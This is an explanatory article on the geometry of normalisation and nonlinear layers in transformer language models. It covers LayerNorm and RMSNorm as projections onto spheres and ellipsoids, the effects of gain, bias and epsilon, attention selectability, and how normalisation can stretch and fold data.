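# Geometric descriptions of normalisation and nonlinear layers in transformer language models

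## What are normalisation and nonlinear layers, and what is a geometric description of one?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all of its arithmetic is linear algebra, multiplying vectors by matrices and adding the results. A few steps are nonlinear. Normalisation layers rescale each vector to a standard size, activation functions transform numbers one at a time (for example, by replacing negative ones with zero), gates multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. These steps account for little of the computation, but without them the stack of matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, so a deep network could compute nothing that one matrix couldn't.

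### The parts of a transformer

The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector that starts as the token's row of d numbers in an embedding matrix. Every later layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width d is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, and several thousand in large models.

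The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several heads compares the vector at the current position with the vectors up to that point, gives each one a weight, and adds a weighted sum of what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, often four times d, applies an activation function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many current models replace the single MLP layer with many MLPs and a router that picks a few for each token, but each MLP still works this way.

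After the last block comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final residual vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token.

Some of the newest models depart from this plan. DeepSeek V4, from 2026, keeps four parallel residual streams and uses learned mappings to mix them from layer to layer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* also lists four streams for Tencent's Hy4, from November 2026. As Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, the DeepSeek model merges the streams into one vector of ordinary size before each attention or MLP layer, so an account of what a single layer does to its input still applies.

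### The formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm to shorten training and keep it stable. For a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d, the layer computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those coordinates, and then standardises them:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² )

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are each a list of d learned numbers, the same for every input. The mean and the standard deviation σ change with the input vector, and σ is called the "normalisation scale".

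Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the division did the useful work and that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm keeps only the division:

RMS(x) = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² )

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x)

When the coordinates of x already average zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm give the same output, apart from the bias. On an English–German translation model, RMSNorm had about the same BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, as LayerNorm (22.4 against 22.6 on one test set and 23.7 against 23.6 on another), and a thousand training steps took 501 seconds instead of 665. Those networks were small by present standards, and RMSNorm's adoption since then is better evidence. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use it.

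Models differ more in where they place normalisation. The original transformer normalised the stream after adding each attention or MLP layer's output to it. GPT-2 and most later models normalise before each layer, a layout called Pre-Norm. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, describes two exceptions. OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output just before adding it to the stream, and Gemma 3 normalises both before and after each layer. Domyn Edge, a small open model from October 2026, also does both. The placement matters for what follows because under Pre-Norm each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, so the stream itself stays a plain sum. It is normalised once more just before the unembedding.

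The common activation functions act on one number at a time.

| Function | Formula | at −3 | at −1 | at 1 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | x / (1 + e^(−x)) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. ReLU gives a neuron a threshold, below which it outputs nothing. GELU, the choice in GPT-2, rounds off ReLU's corner so that the slope changes gradually. SiLU rounds it off more, and today it appears mostly inside gated layers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, write a gated layer, for a normalised input x, as

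W_down( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

where σ now stands for an activation function and not for a standard deviation. With SiLU in that place the layer is SwiGLU, which according to Raschka has largely replaced plain GELU layers.

Softmax acts on a whole list of scores z at once:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A transformer uses it inside each attention head to turn match scores into weights, and at the end to turn logits into probabilities.

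RMSNorm and SwiGLU are therefore the usual pair now. Much of the research on what normalisation and nonlinear layers do in practice has studied GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm and GELU, so its findings may not apply to models that use RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

### Linear, affine and nonlinear

A function f is linear if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all inputs a and b, and f(ca) = c·f(a) for every number c. Multiplication by a matrix is linear. An affine function is a linear function plus a fixed shift, such as Wx + b. It can rotate, stretch, flatten and move shapes, but it keeps straight lines straight (or shrinks them to a point) and never makes parallel lines cross. Any function that is not affine is nonlinear.

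ReLU is not additive. For a = 3 and b = −2, ReLU(a + b) = ReLU(1) = 1, but ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) = 3 + 0 = 3. The two results agree for some inputs, such as a = 3 and b = 2, where both are 5. RMSNorm with its gain set to 1 is not additive either. It sends (3, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 4) to (0, 1.41), which add up to (1.41, 1.41), but it sends the sum of the inputs, (3, 4), to (0.85, 1.13).

This matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out which parts of a model produce a given output. The final residual vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer, and the unembedding is linear. Without the last normalisation, each logit would therefore split exactly into one term per component (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If the embedding contributes 0.5 to a token's logit,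 a head contributes 2 and an MLP layer contributes −1, the logit is 1.5, and the claim that the head raised it by 2 is well defined.

When a neuron applies a ReLU, there can be more than one defensible answer to how much an input contributed to its output. For example, a neuron that receives 3 from a head and −2 from an earlier MLP layer outputs 1. Deleting the head lowers the output from 1 to 0, which suggests that the head contributed 1. Starting with no input and adding only the head raises the output from 0 to 3, which suggests that it contributed 3. The ReLU formula gives no reason to prefer either answer.

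One response is to study models with most of the difficult parts removed. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expanded small transformers into a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit, many of which they could interpret individually. They left out the MLP layers and ignored normalisation, reasoning that LayerNorm is an affine function up to a scale that varies with the input. They called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of the work.

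LayerNorm is affine if its normalisation scale is held fixed. Similarly, a ReLU layer is affine if the set of active neurons is fixed, and an attention head's output is linear in the vectors it copies from if the attention weights are fixed. The nonlinearity comes from how the scale, the active neurons and the attention weights change with the input, so a description of these layers has to capture those changes.

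### Points, lines and regions

A vector with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, and a layer moves points. A geometric description of a layer is an account of where it sends points, lines, planes and regions.

For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons leaves points with two positive coordinates where they are, moves points with one negative coordinate onto an axis, and sends the whole quadrant where both are negative to the origin. The straight segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) becomes three segments, which run down the vertical axis from (0, 2) to (0, 1), diagonally to (1, 0), and along the horizontal axis to (2, 0). All of this follows from the formula max(0, x), but the picture makes it much easier to see which inputs end up at the same point, and so which differences no later layer can recover.

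Two such pictures are older than the recent work on normalisation. One treats features, meaning properties of the input that the model represents, as directions in space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear representations suit a network made mostly of matrices, since a later layer can pick out a direction with a single dot product. They also allow more features than dimensions. In one of the paper's experiments, a network with a ReLU at its output had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it kept two and discarded the rest. When each was rarely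 present, it stored extra features in overlapping directions, which a purely linear model never did, and the ReLU filtered out the small errors from the overlap.

Researchers still dispute how far the idea holds in language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Several models represent the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, and the result of a test can depend on how one defines the feature. Linear readouts from a small model trained on the board game Othello identified black and white pieces only 62–75% of the time, but "mine" and "yours" 99% of the time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that "direction"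 covers several different objects. A vector added to an activation to change behaviour and a vector used to read a property off it are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Normalisation may push models towards directions, since rescaling preserves a feature stored in a vector's direction but not one stored in its length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions this as a possible incentive, not an established cause.

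The other picture describes the layers more than the vectors between them. A ReLU network is affine wherever no neuron switches on or off, so it divides its input space into linear regions, also called polytopes, and applies one affine map in each. The three pieces of the bent segment above come from three such regions. A 2023 update to the framework of Elhage and colleagues lists this "polytope lens", from Black and colleagues, as an alternative to superposition or at least another perspective on it. The picture is exact for ReLU but only approximate for GELU and SiLU, which have no sharp corners. It does not naturally fit normalisation, which bends space smoothly and so has no separate pieces.

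### Three tests for a description

A geometric description should first of all be mathematically correct, which algebra can usually settle. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes LayerNorm as placing every token's vector on a sphere, with the tokens as particles that travel across it towards the next word. The sphere is exact for the normalisation step alone, but the learned gain turns it into an ellipsoid, as Molina also points out.

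Only measurement can show whether trained models behave as a geometric description suggests. A layer may be capable of an operation that training never produces. Conversely, a component that adds nothing to what the network can compute may still help training. Wang and colleagues prove that the gain in Pre-Norm models is such a component, because the next matrix can absorb it. But when they trained small Llama models without it, the final loss was about 0.028 higher, and still 0.015 higher after they retuned the learning rate.

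A description can pass both tests and still not be useful, so it should also help someone explain or predict what a model does. Describing features as directions has had some success here. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge steered the model's text towards the bridge. Molina's case is weaker because one can state his findings without mentioning a sphere. He found that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has clear attention patterns in early layers and heads that specialise in particular subjects in later ones.

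## What does LayerNorm do to a vector, step by step?

Each step of LayerNorm has a simple geometric description. Subtracting the mean moves the vector onto a hyperplane, and dividing by the standard deviation puts it on a sphere inside that hyperplane. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts the ellipsoid's centre. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes the first two steps this way, and *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) examines the gain and bias in more detail.

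### The plane and the sphere

The vector x = (3, 1, −1, 1) has d = 4 coordinates, and their mean is 1. Subtracting the mean leaves (2, 0, −2, 0), whose coordinates sum to zero, as always happens after this step. A vector's coordinate sum is its dot product with (1, 1, 1, 1), so the centred vector is perpendicular to the all-ones direction. All vectors perpendicular to that direction form a hyperplane, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the full space.

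The step is a projection. It splits x into (1, 1, 1, 1), the part along the all-ones direction, and (2, 0, −2, 0), the part perpendicular to it, and discards the first. It is also linear, since it amounts to multiplying x by the matrix

P = I − (1/d) **1** **1**ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and **1** the all-ones vector.

The standard deviation σ equals the length of the centred vector divided by √d. Here the length is √8 and σ is √2. Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1, so dividing by σ gives one of length √d. The output is (√2, 0, −√2, 0), or about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and its length is 2, the square root of 4. In GPT-2 Small every normalised vector has length √768, about 27.7, before the gain and bias act. The two steps together are

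√d · Px / ‖Px‖

where the bars stand for length.

Some changes to x don't affect this output. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (13, 11, 9, 11), which has mean 11 and the same centred vector, (2, 0, −2, 0). Doubling the centred vector while keeping the mean at 1 gives (5, 1, −3, 1). Its centred vector is (4, 0, −4, 0) and its standard deviation is 2√2. Both have doubled, so the output is the same.

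Brody and colleagues work out exactly which inputs share an output. The centred vector and the all-ones direction span a two-dimensional plane, which the line along the all-ones direction cuts in half. LayerNorm sends every input on one side of the line to (√2, 0, −√2, 0) and every input on the other side to (−√2, 0, √2, 0).

With d = 2, the hyperplane is a line, and the sphere of radius √2 meets it at two points. The output is (1, −1) if the first coordinate is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is larger. The size of the difference has no effect, so (5, 3) and (1000, −2) give the same result. With d = 3, the outputs form a circle of radius √3, and a single angle describes each one. LayerNorm preserves the order of the coordinates, because it subtracts the same number from each and divides by a positive one. The circle therefore divides into six equal arcs, one for each possible ordering.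 For general d, the output surface has d − 2 dimensions, which is 766 in GPT-2 Small.

Losing two dimensions looks drastic in a drawing but is a tiny change in a real model. Where a layer places its points before normalising them still matters, because it determines which differences between them survive. This dependence makes stretching and folding possible.

### The ellipsoid

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state the effect of the gain and bias as an equation that every output z satisfies:

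Σ (zᵢ − βᵢ)² / γᵢ² = d

After LayerNorm applies the gain γ and bias β, the output y lies on an ellipsoid centred on β, where the sum of ((yᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ)² over all coordinates equals the dimension d. For example, a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) and a bias of (0, 0, 0, 1) take the normalised vector (√2, 0, −√2, 0) to (2√2, 0, −√2, 1). The terms of the sum are then 2, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to d = 4.

The gain also tilts the plane. Normalised vectors are perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1), but after this gain, ignoring the bias, they are perpendicular to (½, 1, 1, 1). In general, the new perpendicular direction has entries 1/γᵢ, as Riechers shows for gains with no zero entries. The outputs never vary along that direction, for any input text. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that this follows from the algebra alone, so one can find the direction without running the model. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm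 Transformers* (2026) uses this result to build a diagnostic for large language models.

Riechers also finds the principal axes, which are an ellipsoid's perpendicular axes of symmetry. For the full ellipsoid, they are the coordinate axes, with half-lengths √d·|γᵢ|. LayerNorm's outputs lie only on the slice where the tilted plane cuts the ellipsoid, and this slice has its own principal axes. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains, α the vector of reciprocals 1/γᵢ, and Π₂ = I − ααᵀ/(αᵀα) the projection onto the tilted plane. The slice's principal axes are the eigenvectors of Π₂G⁻²Π₂ other than α, and an axis with eigenvalue λ has half-length √(d/λ).

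For d = 3 and a gain of (2, 1, 1), the circle of radius √3 becomes an ellipse. Its longer half-axis has length 3 and points along (4, −1, −1), and its shorter one still has length √3 and points along (0, 1, −1). The full ellipsoid extends to 3.46 along the first coordinate, but no output reaches that point because it is not on the tilted plane.

Kan and colleagues use the ellipsoid in an argument about training. If a model normalises each layer's output as well as its input, each layer's addition to the residual stream lies on a bounded surface, so the average size of the stream's coordinates can grow at most linearly with depth. Their bound for Pre-Norm with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is exponential. Both bounds are upper limits, and real growth can be much slower. The results of a small number of training runs were consistent with this argument. With a GPT-2 model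 of 124 million parameters, one of five Pre-Norm runs diverged with weight decay and three of five diverged without it, while none of the ten runs that normalised both input and output diverged.

### The small constant in the denominator

If all the coordinates of x are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Software avoids this by dividing by √(σ² + ε) instead of σ, where ε defaults to 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch. The output for an input such as (1, 1, 1, 1) is then just the bias.

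The constant also scales every other output by σ/√(σ² + ε), which puts it inside the sphere. For the worked vector, this factor differs from 1 by less than three parts in a million. For a vector with σ = 0.001 it is 0.30, so the output is far from the surface. The possible outputs therefore fill the segment between the two points for d = 2, and a disc for d = 3. They still lie in the same plane, because dividing a vector by a different number doesn't move it off the plane.

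Vectors in trained models seem to be too long for ε to matter. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and recorded the vectors before and after each normalisation layer. Llama-3 8B had the shortest vectors, with an average length of 12.1 for d = 4,096. That makes the mean square coordinate about 0.036, or 3,600 times the default ε.

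The same measurements support the description of LayerNorm's outputs as lying at a nearly fixed distance from the origin. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors entering normalisation had an average length of 237, and the longest reached 7,186. After the first LayerNorm of each block, the average was 21.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a maximum of 37. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect of gain and bias on length as marginal, but their measurements show a large effect. Without gain and bias, the length in GPT-2 XL would be exactly 40. In GPT-Neo 1.3B it would be 45, while the measured average was 6.7.

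### How the output responds to a small change

Suppose a layer adds a small vector δ to x. The centred vector changes by Pδ. The standard deviation changes too, by (z · δ)/d, where z is the normalised vector, and this matters because σ sits in the denominator. The quotient rule combines the two effects, and Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, carry out the calculation in full:

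change in output ≈ (1/σ) · ( I − (1/d) **1** **1**ᵀ − (1/d) z zᵀ ) δ

The first subtraction removes the part of δ along the all-ones direction. The second removes the part along z, the direction of the centred vector. LayerNorm then divides the rest of δ by σ, which leaves its direction unchanged, and multiplies each coordinate by its gain.

Adding a multiple of (2, 0, −2, 0) to the worked vector does not change the output. Adding (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1), which is perpendicular to both removed directions, changes the output by about (0, 0.07, 0, −0.07), the same vector divided by √2. Raising only the second coordinate by 0.1 changes every coordinate of the output, by about (−0.018, 0.053, −0.018, −0.018).

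Because LayerNorm divides by σ, the same addition has half the effect on a vector whose centred part is twice as long. With ε included, the part of δ along z is multiplied by ε/(σ² + ε) instead of vanishing. Including ε also limits the derivative before the gain to at most 1/√ε, about 316 at the default ε, according to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026).

In the original transformer layout, which normalises the stream itself after every addition, the error signal that updates the early layers passes backwards through every LayerNorm. Each one multiplies the signal by at most the largest gain divided by σ, so large values of σ can make it fade. Trochelmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the variance σ² exceeds 1, scale down what each layer adds, and replace the lists of gains and biases with single numbers. In a comparison of 48-layer models, the best of three runs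 with these changes had a perplexity of 19.1, against 24.8 for the plain layout and 20.2 for a GPT-2-style Pre-Norm model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Removing any one of the changes made the results worse, so the variance penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

LayerNorm removes little from a vector, which is reassuring for interpretability. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that a feature stored along a fixed direction in the stream still has a fixed direction after LayerNorm, unless the original direction was the all-ones direction. But the feature's size after LayerNorm depends on σ, and therefore on everything else in the stream.

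Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, tested the same idea on reading directions. In a model with d = 512, they computed the directions used to predict pronouns, to tell C from Python code, and to predict a politician's party, once with the derivative of LayerNorm and once ignoring LayerNorm. The two versions differed by 2 to 4 degrees. For a random reading direction, their theorem bounds the average angle at about 5 degrees, because removing two directions out of 512 takes away very little. The result covers only direction, so ignoring LayerNorm can still give the wrong magnitude.

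### RMSNorm on the same vector

RMSNorm skips the projection and divides (3, 1, −1, 1) by its root mean square, √3. The output is (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), which also has length 2 but is not perpendicular to the all-ones direction. Doubling the input doesn't change the output, but adding 10 to every coordinate of the input moves the output most of the way to (1, 1, 1, 1).

| | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
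|---|---|---|
| Output for (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Output for (13, 11, 9, 11) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.17, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99) |
| Inputs that share an output | half of a plane | a ray from the origin |
| Possible outputs, d = 2 | two points | a circle |
| Possible outputs, d = 3 | a circle | a sphere |
| Directions the derivative removes | all-ones and the centred vector | the vector itself |
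| After the gain (and bias) | a slice of an ellipsoid centred on β | a whole ellipsoid centred on the origin |

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out that the RMSNorm ellipsoid is a sphere only if every entry of the gain has the same absolute value. RMSNorm also has no counterpart to the direction with entries 1/γᵢ, because its output varies along every direction.

LayerNorm without its bias is the projection P followed by RMSNorm. Since P is a matrix, an earlier linear layer can absorb it, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses an exact replacement of this kind wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer. The same method works on a whole Pre-Norm transformer. Subtracting the mean from every embedding vector and from everything the layers write to the residual stream leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because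 every later LayerNorm would have removed those means anyway. The subtraction therefore doesn't let a transformer compute anything new, though it could make some functions easier to learn.

### What the subtraction does for attention

Brody and colleagues found a task where the projection matters. An attention head scores each position by taking the dot product of that position's key with a query from the current position. They treat the normalised vector itself as the key and fold the head's matrices into the query. After the projection, every key is perpendicular to the all-ones direction. A query along that direction therefore gives every key a score of zero, so all positions get equal weight and the head computes a plain average. With the learned gain γ, a query along 1/γᵢ has the same effect.

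A model needs plain averaging to find the most common token in a sequence. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head, d = 8 and 584 parameters on this task, using sequences of 50 tokens from 20 classes. Over ten random seeds, the model needed about three times as many training steps without the projection as with it. With the projection, the queries turned towards the all-ones direction during training, as the explanation predicts. The model without the projection still learned the task eventually, and a head can also produce equal weights without the projection by making its query zero. In this experiment, the projection made learning easier for a very small model, but Brody and colleagues report that the effect is less evident in larger ones.

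Their second finding concerns the division, so it also applies to RMSNorm. Suppose there are four keys in two dimensions: (1, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−1, 0). The query (1, 0) points straight at the first key, but scores it at 1 and the next two at 3. No other query scores the first key highest either, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and the largest dot product over a set of points is always at the outer edge. Brody and colleagues call such keys "unselectable". Rescaling all four keys to the same length makes the query (1, 0) score the first key highest. On a sphere, every key can be selected this way, since a query pointing at a key gives that key the top score.

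They counted unselectable keys in four-layer language models with d = 8, trained for 50,000 steps on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of keys that were unselectable at the input to each attention layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the division | 51.0 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Trained with LayerNorm, before it acts | 44.8 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 26.1 |
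| Trained with LayerNorm, after it acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model without the division also had higher training and test loss. The zeros in the last row follow from geometry, but the high numbers above them depend on d being so small. In eight dimensions, a long text easily has some keys inside the hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them). In 768 dimensions, if there are at most 769 points in general position, none is inside the hull of the others. Lying on a sphere also doesn't guarantee that no key is inside the hull of the others in GPT-2 Small, because each head compares queries and keys in only 64 dimensions. Projecting points on a sphere to fewer dimensions can put some inside the hull of the others, as when three points on a circle are projected onto a line and one lands between the other two.

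### Do large models need the subtraction?

If hidden vectors had a large component along the all-ones direction, removing it would matter. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between hidden vectors and the all-ones direction in their seven models. An angle of 90 degrees means the component is zero.

| Model | Normalisation | Mean angle before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° |
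| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.6° |
| Pythia 1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.9° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.7° |
| Pythia 6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° |
| Llama-2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° |
| Llama-3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° |

They conclude that the subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. In six of the models, the subtraction does remove almost nothing. A vector at 88.7 degrees to the all-ones vector has about 0.05% of its squared length in that direction. In GPT-2 XL the share is about 4%, which is small but not negligible.

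The near-right angles are roughly what one would expect if training treats the all-ones direction like any other, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. In the Pre-Norm models with LayerNorm, the component along this direction has no effect on any later layer, so making it larger would not reduce the loss. The two Llama models are better evidence because RMSNorm does not prevent them from using the direction. Even in those models, a small component could carry information that a later layer amplifies, which an average angle can't rule out.

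Gupta and colleagues also report that normalisation rotates vectors, by 11 to 49 degrees on average at the first normalisation layer of each block. Dividing by a number can't rotate a vector, and Llama's RMSNorm has no subtraction or bias, so its rotations (17 degrees in Llama-2 and 20 in Llama-3) must come entirely from the gain.

### A difference in effective complexity

*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) compares the two layers by their effect on the matrix that comes next, using the local learning coefficient. This measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, works as a count of the parameters that matter near a trained solution. If all k parameters of a simple linear model affect the loss, the coefficient is k/2. Each independent direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers it by one half.

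LayerNorm creates directions in weight space that don't affect the loss. Adding the same number t to every entry in one row of a matrix that multiplies normalised vectors changes the row's dot product with an input by t times the sum of the input's coordinates, which is zero. A matrix with m rows therefore has m such directions, which lowers the coefficient by m/2. RMSNorm doesn't fix the sum of the coordinates, so the same change affects the loss and the coefficient doesn't fall. Chun proves this for a single linear layer with squared loss and targets that the layer can match exactly.

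The measurements mostly agree with the theory. With m = 4 the predicted drop is 2, and the estimated drop was about 2 after LayerNorm for input sizes from 6 to 18, and roughly 0 after RMSNorm. In a separate test with m = 4 and d = 5, the estimate was 9.9 for inputs confined to a flat hyperplane and 12.0 for unconstrained inputs. The exact values are 8 and 10, so both estimates were about 2 too high, but the difference between them was close to the correct value of 2. Inputs on three kinds of curved surface gave estimates within 0.15 of the unconstrained one. The method failed at m = 10, where runs clustered near 3 and near 7 to 8 instead of the predicted 5. Chun attributes this to the estimator.

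It is unclear how much this matters for a full transformer. The undetectable directions do exist there, but Chun only conjectures that the exact drop of m/2 carries over to each layer of a deep network. The directions are also a small share of the parameters. The matrix that feeds GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so LayerNorm makes 3,072 of about 2.4 million directions undetectable, or 0.13%. Chun also tested whether the drop strengthens attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their content) in a small attention-only transformer, and found no significant difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

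## How can normalisation stretch and fold data?

Normalisation puts every vector on a sphere, at a point determined by the vector's direction. A linear layer just before the normalisation can change that direction, so the two steps together can have effects that neither has alone. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a blog post that Eric Winsor wrote for the AI safety company Conjecture in late 2022, describes two of these effects, which it calls stretching and folding. Both are easy to check by hand on a circle, but it is harder to say how much of either remains in a vector with 768 coordinates.

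### Reducing the layer to one operation

The subtraction of the mean, the gain and the bias are all affine, so neighbouring linear layers can absorb them. What remains is

u(x) = x / √(‖x‖² + ε)

which divides a vector by its length, apart from the small constant. (This ε is d times the one in the software, because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation and not by the length. For GPT-2 Small it is about 0.008.)

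In one dimension, the length of x is its absolute value, so normalising x with a constant ε gives x/√(x² + ε), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A larger ε makes the curve wider, because it reaches 0.71 at x = √ε. With ε = 0, it would jump from −1 to 1 at zero.

In two dimensions the first output coordinate is x/√(x² + y² + ε), so y² + ε replaces the ε of the one-dimensional case. With y fixed at 1, the inputs x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95, which is the S-shaped curve again. Over the same inputs the second output coordinate falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.45 and 0.32, although y stays the same. It falls in the same way for negative x. A large value in one coordinate therefore shrinks the others. A commenter on the post likened this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons in the brain dampen their neighbours.

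Together these outputs form a surface over the (x, y) plane. Conjecture treats the effects of stretching and folding as slices through that surface, each looking like a different activation function.

### Stretching

Spread points evenly around the unit circle, so that y² = 1 − x², multiply each first coordinate by t, and normalise. The circle becomes an ellipse, and each point then slides along its ray from the origin back to the circle. Leaving out ε, the first coordinate changes as follows:

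x → tx / √(t²x² + 1 − x²)

For t = 5 the results are:

| x before | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x after | 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.995 | 1 |

The slope of this curve is t/(1 + (t² − 1)x²)^(3/2). For t = 5, the slope is 5 at x = 0 and 0.04 at x = ±1. Differences in x between nearby points grow where x is between about −0.28 and 0.28, and shrink everywhere else. The share of points with a first coordinate beyond 0.9 in either direction rises from 29% before the stretch to 75% afterwards, so most of the points are bunched near the left and right ends of the circle.

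Conjecture suggests that a network could use this as an approximate sign function, for example on temperature. Suppose x runs from −1 for the coldest reading to 1 for the hottest. The readings −0.1 and 0.1 start 0.2 apart and end up 0.9 apart, while 0.5 and 0.9 start 0.4 apart and end up 0.05 apart. This turns a continuous scale into roughly two groups, "cold" and "hot". The approximation is poor near zero, where a reading of 0.05 maps to only 0.24, but a stretch of 50 would map it to 0.93.

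Stretching never merges two points or changes their order along the axis, so in exact arithmetic a later layer could undo it. Shrinking one axis is equivalent to stretching the other, because (0.2x, y) and (x, 5y) point in the same direction.

### Folding

Now add t to each first coordinate instead of multiplying by it. After normalisation,

x → (x + t) / √(t² + 2tx + 1)

With t = 2, the two ends of the scale map to the same value: x = 1 goes to 3/√9 = 1, and x = −1 goes to 1/√1 = 1. Between them, the output dips to a minimum of 0.87 at x = −1/2.

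The shift has moved the circle's centre to (2, 0), so the origin lies outside the circle. A ray from the origin that meets the circle generally crosses it twice, once on the near side and once on the far side, and normalisation sends both crossings to the same point. For example, the shift moves the points (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) to (1.2, 0.6) and (2, 1), which lie on one ray. Normalisation therefore folds the near side, a third of the circle, onto the other two thirds. All the points now lie within 30 degrees of the horizontal axis.

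Normalisation folds the circle only if t is greater than 1. For smaller t, the shifted circle still surrounds the origin, so each ray from the origin crosses it once and no two points merge. The points bunch towards the right but keep their original order. At t = 1, the circle passes through the origin. The point that started at x = −1 lands there and has no direction, so ε makes its output zero. The output for this point jumps from −1 for every t below 1 to 1 for every t above 1.

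When t > 1, the fold gets shallower as the shift t grows. The minimum is √(1 − 1/t²), at x = −1/t.

| Shift t | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Value of x there | −0.91 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

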